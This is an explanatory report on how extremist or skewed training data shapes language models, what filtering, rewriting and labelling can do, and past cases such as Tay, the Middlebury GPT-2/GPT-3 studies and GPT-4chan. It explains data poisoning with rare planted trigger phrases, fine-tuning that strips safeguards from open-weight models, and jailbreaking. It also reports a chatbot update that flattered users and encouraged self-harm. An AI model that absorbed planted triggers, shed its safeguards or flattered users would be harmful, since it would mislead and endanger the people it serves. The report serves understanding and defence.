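# Training AI on unrepresentative or extremist data: how it makes systems harmful and what data curation can do

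## How training data shapes a model, and what makes data unrepresentative or extremist

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write from text that people have written. Developers gather most of that text from the public web, including news sites, reference works, blogs and discussion boards. The model's opinions and manners come largely from this text, so a collection that over-represents a narrow group can leave the model with that group's outlook. This is a serious problem when the group is an extremist movement. Extremist writing is already in the collections that developers use. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) estimates that it makes up roughly one document in 2,000 in one large open collection. Supporters of extremist movements can also deliberately train models on this writing, and hostile outsiders can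 plant text where developers will collect it.

### The stages of training

Developers first assemble a training corpus, the collection of documents the model will learn from. They curate it by removing duplicates, balancing topics and sources, and running filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove unwanted documents. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text across the whole corpus. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. The result is a base model, which continues any text a user gives it in whatever style the text suggests and has no settled character.

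Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have people or automatic checks score its attempts, and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen data set. Developers fine-tune models as part of post-training, but anyone else with access to a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can fine-tune it too. Some companies publish these parameters, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

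### Why a model imitates its corpus

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability, p, to the text that actually comes next in each passage of the corpus. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters solely to make the average of −log p over the corpus as small as possible. The quantity −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose that 90% of the documents in a corpus that open in a certain way continue with a civil remark and 10% with an insult. A model that gives the civil remark probability q has an average score of −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99. The best score is the minimum, 0.33, at q = 0.9, where the model gives insults the same 10% probability as their frequency in these documents. A model that was always civil would have an infinitely bad score, because it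 would give zero probability to insults that do occur.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the general form of this result. Minimising the average is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from the corpus to the model. With enough data and training, the gap closes. They also describe the corpus as a mixture of authors. The probability of a reply u in a context c is

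p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for the unseen state of the author, including beliefs, mood and aims. Generating text then amounts to drawing a likely author given the context, and writing as that author would.

The second factor, p(z | c), explains how a tiny share of a corpus can dominate some of a model's output. Take a corpus in which 1 document in 2,000 comes from an extremist forum, and a prompt that contains a piece of the forum's slang. If the phrase turns up in one forum post in 50 but in only one document in 500,000 elsewhere, it is 10,000 times likelier on the forum. Bayes' rule, which combines how common a source is with how well it fits the evidence, gives the chance that the forum is the source:

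P(forum | prompt) = (1 × 10,000) ÷ (1 × 10,000 + 1,999 × 1) ≈ 0.83

So the model continues in the forum's voice about 83% of the time, although the forum supplied only 0.05% of its training documents. With a neutral prompt, one equally likely to appear on the forum or elsewhere, it does so only 0.05% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of the training data.

| Forum's share of the training text | Neutral prompt | Prompt 10,000 times likelier on the forum |
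|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.005% | 33% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.99% |
| All of it | 100% | 100% |

The calculation is simplified. It assumes that the model has learned the corpus perfectly, counts a one-line post and a long essay equally, and groups all other authors together. It still gives a rough sense of the proportions. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the forum's documents would move the model up one row, and the chance that it would respond to the loaded prompt in the forum's voice would fall to 33%, far less than a tenfold drop.

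Suppose someone fine-tunes the finished model on the forum alone. Training still minimises the average of −log p(text), but now only over forum posts, so the best-scoring model writes like the forum whatever the prompt. A real run stops short of that, somewhere in the lower rows of the table. Results for the loaded prompt change little, because they were already close to their maximum. The large change is in the middle column, where ordinary openings that used to be safe begin to produce the forum's voice.

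How far the effects of fine-tuning on extremist forum posts spread is an empirical question. People on these forums also write ordinary sentences, such as "My neighbour came round this morning", and fine-tuning directly changes how the model continues them. A chemistry question may never appear in the posts. In that case, fine-tuning does not measure the model's answer to it, and the effect depends on how the adjusted parameters carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning could make every forum post more likely at once by increasing the weight the model gives by default to forum-like authors, which would affect the chemistry answer too.

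### What post-training changes

Most people never use a base model, and the 83% figure does not describe the assistants they do use. Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human replies about the same probability as their own output, as the mixture account predicts. The post-trained versions gave their own output a very high probability and human text a much lower one. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the single consistent voice that post-training aims for. The personality in the reply no longer depends much on the prompt, so a user who types the forum's slang will usually get a reply in the assistant's voice.

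Researchers are less sure where the assistant's own character comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis, shared by several researchers, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the speakers in its corpus and post-training then builds the assistant from fragments of many of them. If so, the assistant's values depend partly on what those fragments contain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support from its study of persona features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a kind of character. In OLMo-3, an open model, these features were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed them but did not erase them, and researchers could still use the early directions to steer the finished assistant. The study covered four traits in two model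 families and did not establish which parts of the corpus had formed the directions, but it is evidence against treating post-training as a fresh start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cites evidence that the curation of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do.

### Three ways data becomes unrepresentative

Data is unrepresentative when its mix of views, behaviour and intentions differs markedly from that of the population the system will serve. People disagree about which population that should be and whether the data should match it faithfully. Data becomes unrepresentative in three ways, which differ in who causes the mismatch and whether it is deliberate.

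A developer may want a fair cross-section of the public and fail to get one from the web. Some people write far more than others, some languages have little text online, and some publishers refuse to let AI developers collect their pages. Website owners use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, what they may take. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

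The effect may already be visible in training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) compared data from before and after 2023 in data sets derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many corpora draw on. The representation of hyperpartisan sites rose by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, while that of politically balanced sites fell by 11.3%. These percentages are changes relative to earlier levels, not shares of the data. A robots.txt file is also only a request. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found a narrower gap in technical blocking, which a crawler cannot simply ignore. Both of the Anthropic crawlers tested were blocked by 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites. Still, each comparison shows the same unintended pattern, with careful publishers withdrawing faster than careless ones.

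**A chosen subculture.** In this case, the person who trains the model picks a narrow source on purpose. This is not harmful in itself. All fine-tuning uses deliberately unrepresentative data. A hospital might train a model on radiological images, and a moderation team might train one on extremist posts so that it can recognise them. The danger depends on both the source and the purpose. For example, a movement's supporters might fine-tune an open-weight model on the movement's own forum so that it will argue their case. They can do this without any influence over the original training data.

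In data poisoning, an outsider places documents where a developer's crawler will collect them, to change what the model learns without the developer's knowledge or consent. Bayes' rule suggests why a small quantity might be enough. If planted pages make up one document in a million but contain a phrase that is 100 million times more likely to appear there than elsewhere, the odds are 100 to 1 that the model will continue that phrase as the poisoner intended. A poisoner can make the ratio as large as they like by inventing the phrase. By the same arithmetic, changing the model's answers to everyday questions is harder, because many genuine documents also address those questions.

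### Prompts and live data

A chatbot can also produce extremist text when its training was ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Extremist text can come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words, or from live data, such as search results or recent posts, which the software fetches and adds to the model's input.

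System prompts and search results change the context c in the equation above, not the parameters. An instruction to speak as a certain sort of person, or a page of search results written by such people, can have the same effect as the forum's slang in the example. The output may be indistinguishable from that of a model fine-tuned on the forum, but the remedy is different. An operator can delete a bad instruction in minutes, whereas a disposition learned in training stays in the parameters and in every copy of them. Filtering next year's corpus doesn't fix the model already in use. To tell the causes apart, an investigator can run the same model with the system prompt removed and web access switched off. Anyone can try this with an open-weight model, but outsiders studying a closed one mostly depend on the company's account.

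Companies study how people use a deployed system and often update it by further fine-tuning, so a conversation that is live data one month can become training data the next.

### A safety problem and a security problem

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about factors such as inputs, goals and training data, and security as resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient notice accidental errors. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against forgery requires cryptography and a secret key.

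In this sense, a skewed sample is a safety problem and planted text is a security problem. As with the checksum, a filter that reliably catches forum posts a crawler swept up by accident may do poorly against someone who rewrites a text until it passes. Lin and colleagues add that each kind of failure can lead to the other. A poisoned model harms uninvolved users, and propagandists can exploit a predictable bias that nobody intended.

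Supporters who fine-tune their own copy of a model fit neither definition well, because they attack nobody's system and the harm is deliberate. Some authorities broaden "safety" to include such cases. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted the prevention of nefarious use as part of safety. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier classifications, records intent and timing separately from subject, which avoids the need to choose between definitions. But it still splits the topic across several headings. Extremism comes under exposure to toxic content, attacks on AI systems come under privacy and security, and propaganda campaigns have their own heading. As a result, two specialists can work on the same contaminated corpus and share very little vocabulary.

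### Three definitions of extremism

Counting extremist documents or filtering them out requires a definition of extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis tried three definitions on the same random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open English-language corpus. They gave several language models one definition at a time and asked whether each document met it.

The first comes from the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*. (Nikolaev and Mattheis date it to 2014, but the wording is from March 2024.) It covers promoting an ideology that rests on "violence, hatred or intolerance" and seeks to destroy other people's fundamental rights, overturn liberal democracy, or create conditions in which others can do either. Intolerance here means active repression, not just dislike. The definition does not cover lawful campaigning or simply holding a belief. It is much narrower than the earlier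 British formula, which *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Withers, quotes as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values".

In *Extremism*, Berger (2018) defines extremism in terms of group identity, as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. The action can range from verbal attack to genocide, and governments as well as movements can be extremist. The word "never" means that violence alone does not make a war extremist, since the need for violence may pass, but a genocidal war is extremist. Disapproving of a religion's teachings is not extremist either, but demanding the arrest or deportation of all its followers is.

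Schmid (2013), in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation and Counter-Radicalisation*, lists traits that extremist groups tend to show many of. These include opposition to democracy and pluralism, intolerance, a belief that the end justifies the means, and a preference for force over persuasion and orders over dialogue. Schmid carefully distinguishes extremists from radicals, who may want sweeping change but accept diversity and argument, and notes that some nineteenth-century radical demands are now mainstream entitlements. The version of the definition that Nikolaev and Mattheis gave their models draws this distinction less carefully, since it also describes extremism as politics that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable.

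The definitions classify some texts differently. A pamphlet for one-party rule that names no enemy group would probably meet Schmid's definition but not Berger's. Whether it met the British definition would depend on whether its programme was based on hatred, violence or repression. Racial abuse with no programme is closer to Berger's definition than to the other two. The table shows the results from Gemma 4, the strictest of the classifying models. A second model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked the texts Gemma 4 flagged, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read ten of the confirmed texts for each definition.

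| Definition | Flagged by Gemma 4 | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini | Mattheis's reading of ten confirmed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | 195 | 150 | 5 extremist, 0 hate speech only, 5 other |
| Berger | 301 | 176 | 2 extremist, 4 hate speech only, 4 other |
| Schmid | 205 | 157 | 3 extremist, 2 hate speech only, 5 other |

"Other" includes news reports about extremists, violent or highly partisan writing, and political texts from outside Europe and North America that Mattheis could not classify without more context. Ten texts per definition is a small sample for comparing the definitions, and the sets overlap heavily. Of the 195 documents that Gemma 4 flagged under the British definition, 154 also met Schmid's.

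The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of definition. Berger's definition flagged the most documents with Gemma 4 and the fewest with Qwen 2.5, an older model. Nikolaev and Mattheis consider the definition too variable for practical screening, but most of the variation comes from Llama 3, whose results they reject as unreliable. Across the other three models, the count under Berger's definition varies less than under any other definition, from 301 to 373.

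The official definition is also hard to apply to training data because the UK government wrote it to help departments decide which people and organisations to fund or meet. Officials are to look first for intention and, where that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. A filter has only one document to assess, often with no author or date. Nikolaev and Mattheis instructed their models to ignore source and author, which is realistic for a corpus of billions of documents but removes the evidence the definition relies on.

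## Four views on what to do about extremist training data

Researchers who write about extremist training data agree that a chatbot should not argue for extremist movements. They disagree about how to prevent this and who should decide. Some would remove extremist material before training, while others would keep it and teach the model to reject it. Analysts of extremism focus mainly on people who deliberately misuse models. Critics of filtering doubt that anyone can identify unacceptable texts without applying their own politics.

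Few of these writers hold purely one position. Much of their evidence comes from related subjects, such as abusive language, weapons research or stories about AI, and may not apply to extremist text.

### Remove it before training

*Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) states this position most plainly. It argues that training on hateful and abusive text may lead a model to write more of it, so developers need to filter such text out of the corpus. Meta took this approach with Llama 3, building filters to remove web domains that its own safety standards ranked as harmful (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

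Nikolaev and Mattheis add reasons specific to extremism. Models can memorise passages word for word, so even a little extremist text in the corpus may reach users, some of them children. They consider gradual normalisation worse, where a chatbot mentions a movement's key texts and advocates without proper commentary. They doubt that freedom of expression is the main issue, because supplying training data differs from a person posting. A developer who leaves a pamphlet out of a corpus does not stop anyone from publishing it.

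Some researchers doubt that post-training can undo the effects of toxic pretraining data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) asked whether further training could ever make a model fully "forget" toxic pretraining text, and suggested that toxic examples might be especially hard to unlearn. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that "alignment is not unlearning", because later safety training suppresses or redirects harmful abilities without removing them. They compare the model to an onion, whose outer layers post-training can peel away without reaching the risks that early pretraining put in the core.

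The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can screen inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads a model can switch the screening off, and a little fine-tuning can undo its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model never learned dangerous material, an attacker can't recover it and has to supply it instead. That may be expensive. The paper points to a collection of fairly harmless texts that researchers use as a stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. The texts and their tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

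These writers qualify their position. O'Brien and colleagues argue for filtering scientific knowledge, but say that filtering appears insufficient against toxic text. Maini and colleagues filter, but they also rewrite much of what they flag, and they conclude that "Safety is not about censorship". Nikolaev and Mattheis think it urgent to act before post-training, but they call it an open question whether developers should remove extremist speech or keep it with proper context. They also warn that removing explicit texts may not be enough, because a model can produce extremist output from borderline material designed to make extreme ideas look normal. The call to filter everything comes most directly from work on hate, abuse and profanity, which are easier to recognise than an ideology.

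### Keep it and teach the model to reject it

Meta took the opposite course with *Llama 2* (2023) and did no additional filtering for toxic text. It wanted the model to be more useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech, and it expected safety training to need fewer examples if the model had already been trained on such language. It added that developers should deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

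Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, turn this into a theory. Like Maini and colleagues, they start from the premise that post-training bypasses what a model has learned about toxicity and does not erase it. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that if the knowledge is going to stay, the developer should make it distinct enough to control. They note that people often cause offence because they do not realise a remark is offensive, and they hope that a model which represents toxicity well will be better at detecting toxicity in its own output.

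The theory depends on how a model stores concepts. Like persona features, they correspond roughly to directions in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to hold them, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if v(i) is perpendicular to all the other directions, and 1 if it is identical or exactly opposite to one of them.

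This matters for steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from an unwanted direction as it writes. Suppose the direction for hatred has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion. A shift of 10 units against hatred then also moves the model 8 units against religion, and its writing about religion suffers. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is 1 unit. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 for 12 concepts in 4 dimensions. But some concepts can overlap less than others. Li and colleagues propose that a concept gets a more separate direction when the corpus contains more text about it. If so, removing hateful text from the corpus would leave the direction for hatred overlapping more with those for more common concepts.

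Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, support the same policy for a different reason, the value of good examples. They study text about AI rather than extremist text. They argue that a corpus full of stories about treacherous AI teaches a model to expect treachery from an AI, and that adding stories of well-behaved AI does more good than deleting the bad ones. Many of the documents they added show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model sees little of that reasoning if the bad stories are only removed. Adding text is also practical because nobody has to find every bad document among billions.

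Rewriting combines the two ideas. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The corpus still contains the history, along with an explanation of why the lynchings were wrong.

Li and colleagues expect adding toxic data to stop helping at some threshold, and they call data selection "an empirical question". They measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated scoring service that might well give a low score to a polite essay in favour of expelling a minority. Their approach also depends on steering. Without it, their models wrote more toxic text as the share of toxic training data rose, and anyone who downloads a model can leave the steering out.

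### Look to the people who choose bad data on purpose

A developer can curate only its own training data. People who study extremists' use of AI tend to start instead with what users do with finished models. Nikolaev and Mattheis cite two examples. Molas and Lopez (2024) examined how far-right users "jailbreak" chatbots (use prompts to get around their safeguards) and share their methods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, reported that mainstream chatbots help users plan violent attacks.

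Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write about misuse in general, but their paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, supplies the technical side of the argument. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make this harder. There is a precedent in image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

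A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. OpenAI cannot check who those people are or watch for misuse either.

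This problem is harder for ideology than for weapons science, because filtering can hinder an attacker only if the missing material is scarce, and extremist writing is not. The 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used came from a published research data set covering three and a half years of the site's "politically incorrect" board. A movement's supporters also have their own forums and don't need an expert to tell them which posts are authentic. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

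Better methods of shaping models can also help extremists. Tice and colleagues concede that their technique, like any other for instilling values, could help people with bad aims, but they think anyone who wanted a misaligned model would find simpler ways to get one.

The remedies that follow mostly concern how models are released and monitored, rather than their training data. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the parameters. They also call for better ways to trace where a modified model came from and how people use it. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the risks of open-weight models depend partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, and that safeguards inside the model may not be enough.

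Neither group concludes that developers should stop filtering. Casper and colleagues count data curation among the main technical safeguards. Curation might also help against jailbreaking, since the user can draw out only what the model has learned or what they paste in themselves. And a focus on determined extremists does little for ordinary users, who may be shown part of a manifesto without looking for one.

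### No sample is neutral

Someone has to decide what a filter removes. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for language model researchers, calls the question of which data is "dirty" highly subjective and advises treating harm as a spectrum. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) argue that decisions about what to suppress depend on norms, context and the perspectives of different social groups. They object to safety categories that impose a "view from nowhere", as if the people who created them had no position of their own.

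Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, explain how well-meant toxicity classifiers can mistake harmless text by or about minorities for abuse. Developers train these classifiers on comments that people have labelled, and labellers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Minorities are also frequent targets of real abuse, so the names of their communities appear in many toxic comments. Suppose a third of the comments mentioning Muslims are abusive, compared with a tenth of all comments. The word "Muslim" then becomes evidence of abuse, and a classifier that relies on it will give a Muslim woman's account of her own week a higher toxicity score if she uses the word.

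Xu and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond lost text. People may have to change their dialect to get a useful answer, and a system that avoids a subject can add to the stigma around it. They give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Their experiments covered methods that developers apply after pretraining, not corpus filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, makes the same complaint about corpus filters. It found that these filters reduce harmful content but also make vulnerable groups scarcer in the data. Stranisci and colleagues use the term "epistemic erasure" for the combined effect of filters that remove mentions of a group before training and guardrails that suppress them when the model is in use.

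Politics raises the same difficulty. Stranisci and colleagues include the loss of political viewpoints among the possible harms of removal, since a model cannot represent an outlook that barely appears in its training data. A developer who adopted the British government's definition of extremism would also be applying one state's judgement about which politics are unacceptable to text from around the world.

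A corpus can be skewed even when it is left largely unfiltered. In the largely unfiltered English data for *Llama 2*, 69.4% of the documents that named a nationality included the word "American". Selection rules can also skew a corpus, even when they look impartial. *RealToxicityPrompts* warns that crude rules, such as lists of banned words or thresholds based on users' votes, can bias a corpus in ways its makers did not intend. Claims that a corpus is representative therefore need as much scrutiny as claims that it is clean.

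The critics want developers to be more accountable for their filtering. Stranisci and colleagues ask developers to publish how often their word lists flag content about different groups, and to consult members of those groups about how the corpus represents them. *Ethics Whitepaper* recommends that developers justify their filters and test them for bias.

Stranisci and colleagues say they worry that others will use their findings to attack laws against hate speech, and that their aim is to protect vulnerable groups more effectively. They face a hard trade-off because the minorities whose text a crude filter removes are often the people extremist text attacks. Filtering too little or too much can therefore hurt them.

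### Where the views are compatible

The positions are less opposed than their slogans suggest. Kyle O'Brien, for example, co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, which favours filtering; *Alignment Pretraining*, which favours adding good examples; and the paper by Casper and colleagues on open-weight models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the first two views. They hypothesise that a filter can keep out knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small number of documents, but that a propensity, such as a readiness to abuse people, can emerge without precise facts. A model may even need to have seen some bad behaviour to resist it. Extremist writing contains both kinds of material. If the hypothesis is right, a developer should remove a manual for attacking a power station, but deleting every racist rant might achieve little. The hypothesis is speculative, and it is hard to apply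 to ideology, because a movement's doctrines, heroes and code words are specific knowledge but the hostility they serve is a propensity.

Tice and colleagues propose a similar mixture for text about AI. They would add good examples, put existing accounts of bad behaviour in context, and filter selectively where the details are especially harmful. For extremism, this might mean removing attack instructions and raw propaganda, keeping news reports and survivors' testimony, and adding well-argued replies to the movement's claims. The developer could also publish what its filters removed and monitor how people used the model after release. None of these steps would conflict with the principles of any of the four groups.

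Labelling is another compromise. Maini and colleagues insert a special marker at random points in harmful passages, so that the model learns to associate the marker with them. As the model generates text, their software checks how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation and discards the half with the highest probabilities. This lets the developer keep the harmful text in the corpus while steering the model away from producing more like it. Someone with a copy of the model could presumably use the same marker to steer it towards harmful text.

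Some conflicts remain. A developer cannot keep a manifesto in its original wording and also be sure that the model will not recite it. Rewriting the manifesto with added commentary reduces that risk, but someone must decide what the commentary says. In practice, another language model writes it, with whatever slant it picked up from its own training. Outsiders need to know how a filter works to check how it treats minorities, but the same details would help a propagandist write text that gets past the filter.

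### The questions that divide them

Several of the disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them:

- **How much extremist text reaches models by accident, and can filters find it?** Removal depends on filters that catch most of the material without discarding a great deal else.
- **How little text does it take to change a model's outlook?** If a small set is enough, even a good filter may not protect a model, and a few supporters with a modest budget can build the chatbot they want.
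- **Does extremism behave more like knowledge or like a propensity?** Filtering looks promising if it resembles knowledge. Otherwise the case for teaching by example is stronger.
- **Do findings about toxic language and stories about AI apply to ideology?** Li and colleagues worked with models of about 1 billion parameters and Tice and colleagues with 6.9 billion, far below the largest commercial systems. Neither tested whether a model would adopt a movement's beliefs.
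- **Where does the extremist output that people actually encounter come from?** Possible sources include ordinary training data, jailbreaks, bad instructions, planted text and purpose-built models. Corpus filtering acts on only some of these.
- **Can better tools stop filters from silencing minorities?** Xu and colleagues trace most of the damage to faulty labels, which developers could improve. Stranisci and colleagues argue that machine-learning methods cannot define erasure without human judgement.

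Other disagreements are about values, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence:

- **Whom should the training data represent?** A faithful sample of the web includes extremists in proportion to how much they write. Someone who thinks they should have a smaller share, or none, is appealing to something other than accuracy.
- **What should a model be able to do with extremist ideas?** A historian may want a manifesto summarised and a moderator may want its code words explained. A model good enough at both could probably also write a new manifesto.
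- **How many harmless texts is it acceptable to lose in order to remove a harmful one, and does it matter whose they are?** An error rate that looks small across a whole corpus can be large for one dialect or community.
- **Who should draw the line?** Developers have the access, governments have a public mandate, at least in democracies, and the groups most affected have the most direct knowledge of the harm. They will not always agree.
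- **Are the benefits of open-weight models worth misuse that nobody can reverse?** Publishing a model's parameters lets independent researchers study its flaws and spreads control beyond a few companies. It also gives every extremist movement a capable model to retrain.

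## What systems trained on or exposed to extremist speech have done

Chatbots have produced extremist text in public since at least 2016. Extremist training data explains some of these cases, while operators' instructions and users' messages explain others. The cause is clearest when researchers built the system themselves and described how they did it. The best-known cases are the least certain because the companies published little about their systems.

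### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within hours Tay was posting racist and misogynist messages, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft shut the account down less than a day after launch.

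The extremist material came from users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and the system's inoffensive behavior when it went online supports this. Microsoft's public explanation left unclear whether the users changed the model or only its output. Tay would repeat a sentence on request, and some of the worst posts were just repetitions, which require no learning. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay later generated offensive posts of its own. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the users as having "effectively fine-tuned" the chatbot. That is plausible for a system advertised as learning from conversation, and it would make Tay an early case of data poisoning. Tay could also have been imitating the current conversation, with no lasting change to the model.

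### The Middlebury studies

The research centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California ran two early tests on OpenAI's models. One used training and the other used only prompts, so together they show what each method can do.

In 2019 the centre fine-tuned GPT-2, an open-weight model, on writings from four ideologies: white supremacy, Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes the results. After half a day of training on white supremacist manifestos, the model answered most prompts with convincing extremist text. The evidence that the training data caused this is strong, because the researchers chose the data and knew what the model was like beforehand. The result also fits the earlier arithmetic of fine-tuning on a single forum.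 But the model was a crude propaganda tool, because everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto and a white supremacist version could not easily be turned to Islamism.

For the centre's 2020 study, McGuffie and Newhouse used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers. They did no training and could change only the prompt. They asked whether QAnon, the anonymous poster behind an American conspiracy theory about a secret satanic elite, was really a military intelligence official. GPT-3's answer was that there was no evidence of it. When they put three slanted questions and answers at the start of the prompt and asked again, the answer was yes. GPT-3 had also generated an answer that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments, but after the slanted examples it generated one that QAnon was not antisemitic.

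The parameters were identical in both conditions, so the examples must have caused the change. But GPT-3's answers also included details about the movement's beliefs that were not in the prompt's three short examples. It could also continue discussions from a defunct neo-Nazi forum in the voices of several members, and write antisemitic text in Russian. It had learned this material in pretraining, although nobody had set out to train it on extremism.

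This makes the GPT-3 study better evidence for the dangers of accidental exposure than its design might suggest. Filtering out the conspiracy theory's own literature might have reduced what the model could produce about it, but the model would still have learned the main claims from news coverage. McGuffie and Newhouse report samples, not rates, but they took them from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so they did not pick a few successes from hundreds of failures. The main reason for caution is the study's age, since GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, not a post-trained assistant. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about unregulated copies.

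### GPT-4chan and other forum models

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, made a public version of the 2019 experiment. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" 4chan board that Li and colleagues also used. The Next Web reports that he also built in the board's thread structure so the model could write replies like a regular user. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, recounts that Kilcher called the result "good, in a terrible sense" and said it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust of all information.

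In June 2022 Kilcher released GPT-4chan to the public and disclosed that bots running on it had been posting to /pol/ without identifying themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259*, which classes the case as intentional, reports that they posted thousands of messages. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that experts objected to an experiment on people who had not agreed to it. The computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, both of Stanford, led a statement against the deployment, signed by academics and engineers from universities and the main AI companies. The statement said Kilcher's actions "deserve censure", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, later withdrew it.

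Fine-tuning clearly gave GPT-4chan its style, but the bots' posts are weaker evidence of how much it changed the model. The bots were replying inside /pol/ threads, and the slang there would have made even the original GPT-J sound somewhat more like the board. Measuring the effect of the training would require giving both models the same neutral prompts and counting the hateful replies.

Kilcher ran GPT-4chan through a set of standard tests. According to The Gradient, it slightly outperformed other models on TruthfulQA, a test in which a model picks the most truthful of several answers. This doesn't show that training on 4chan makes models honest. TruthfulQA's questions are built around popular misconceptions, so models that repeat what people commonly say get them wrong. A model trained on a board whose users distrust everything may avoid the common answer just because it is common.

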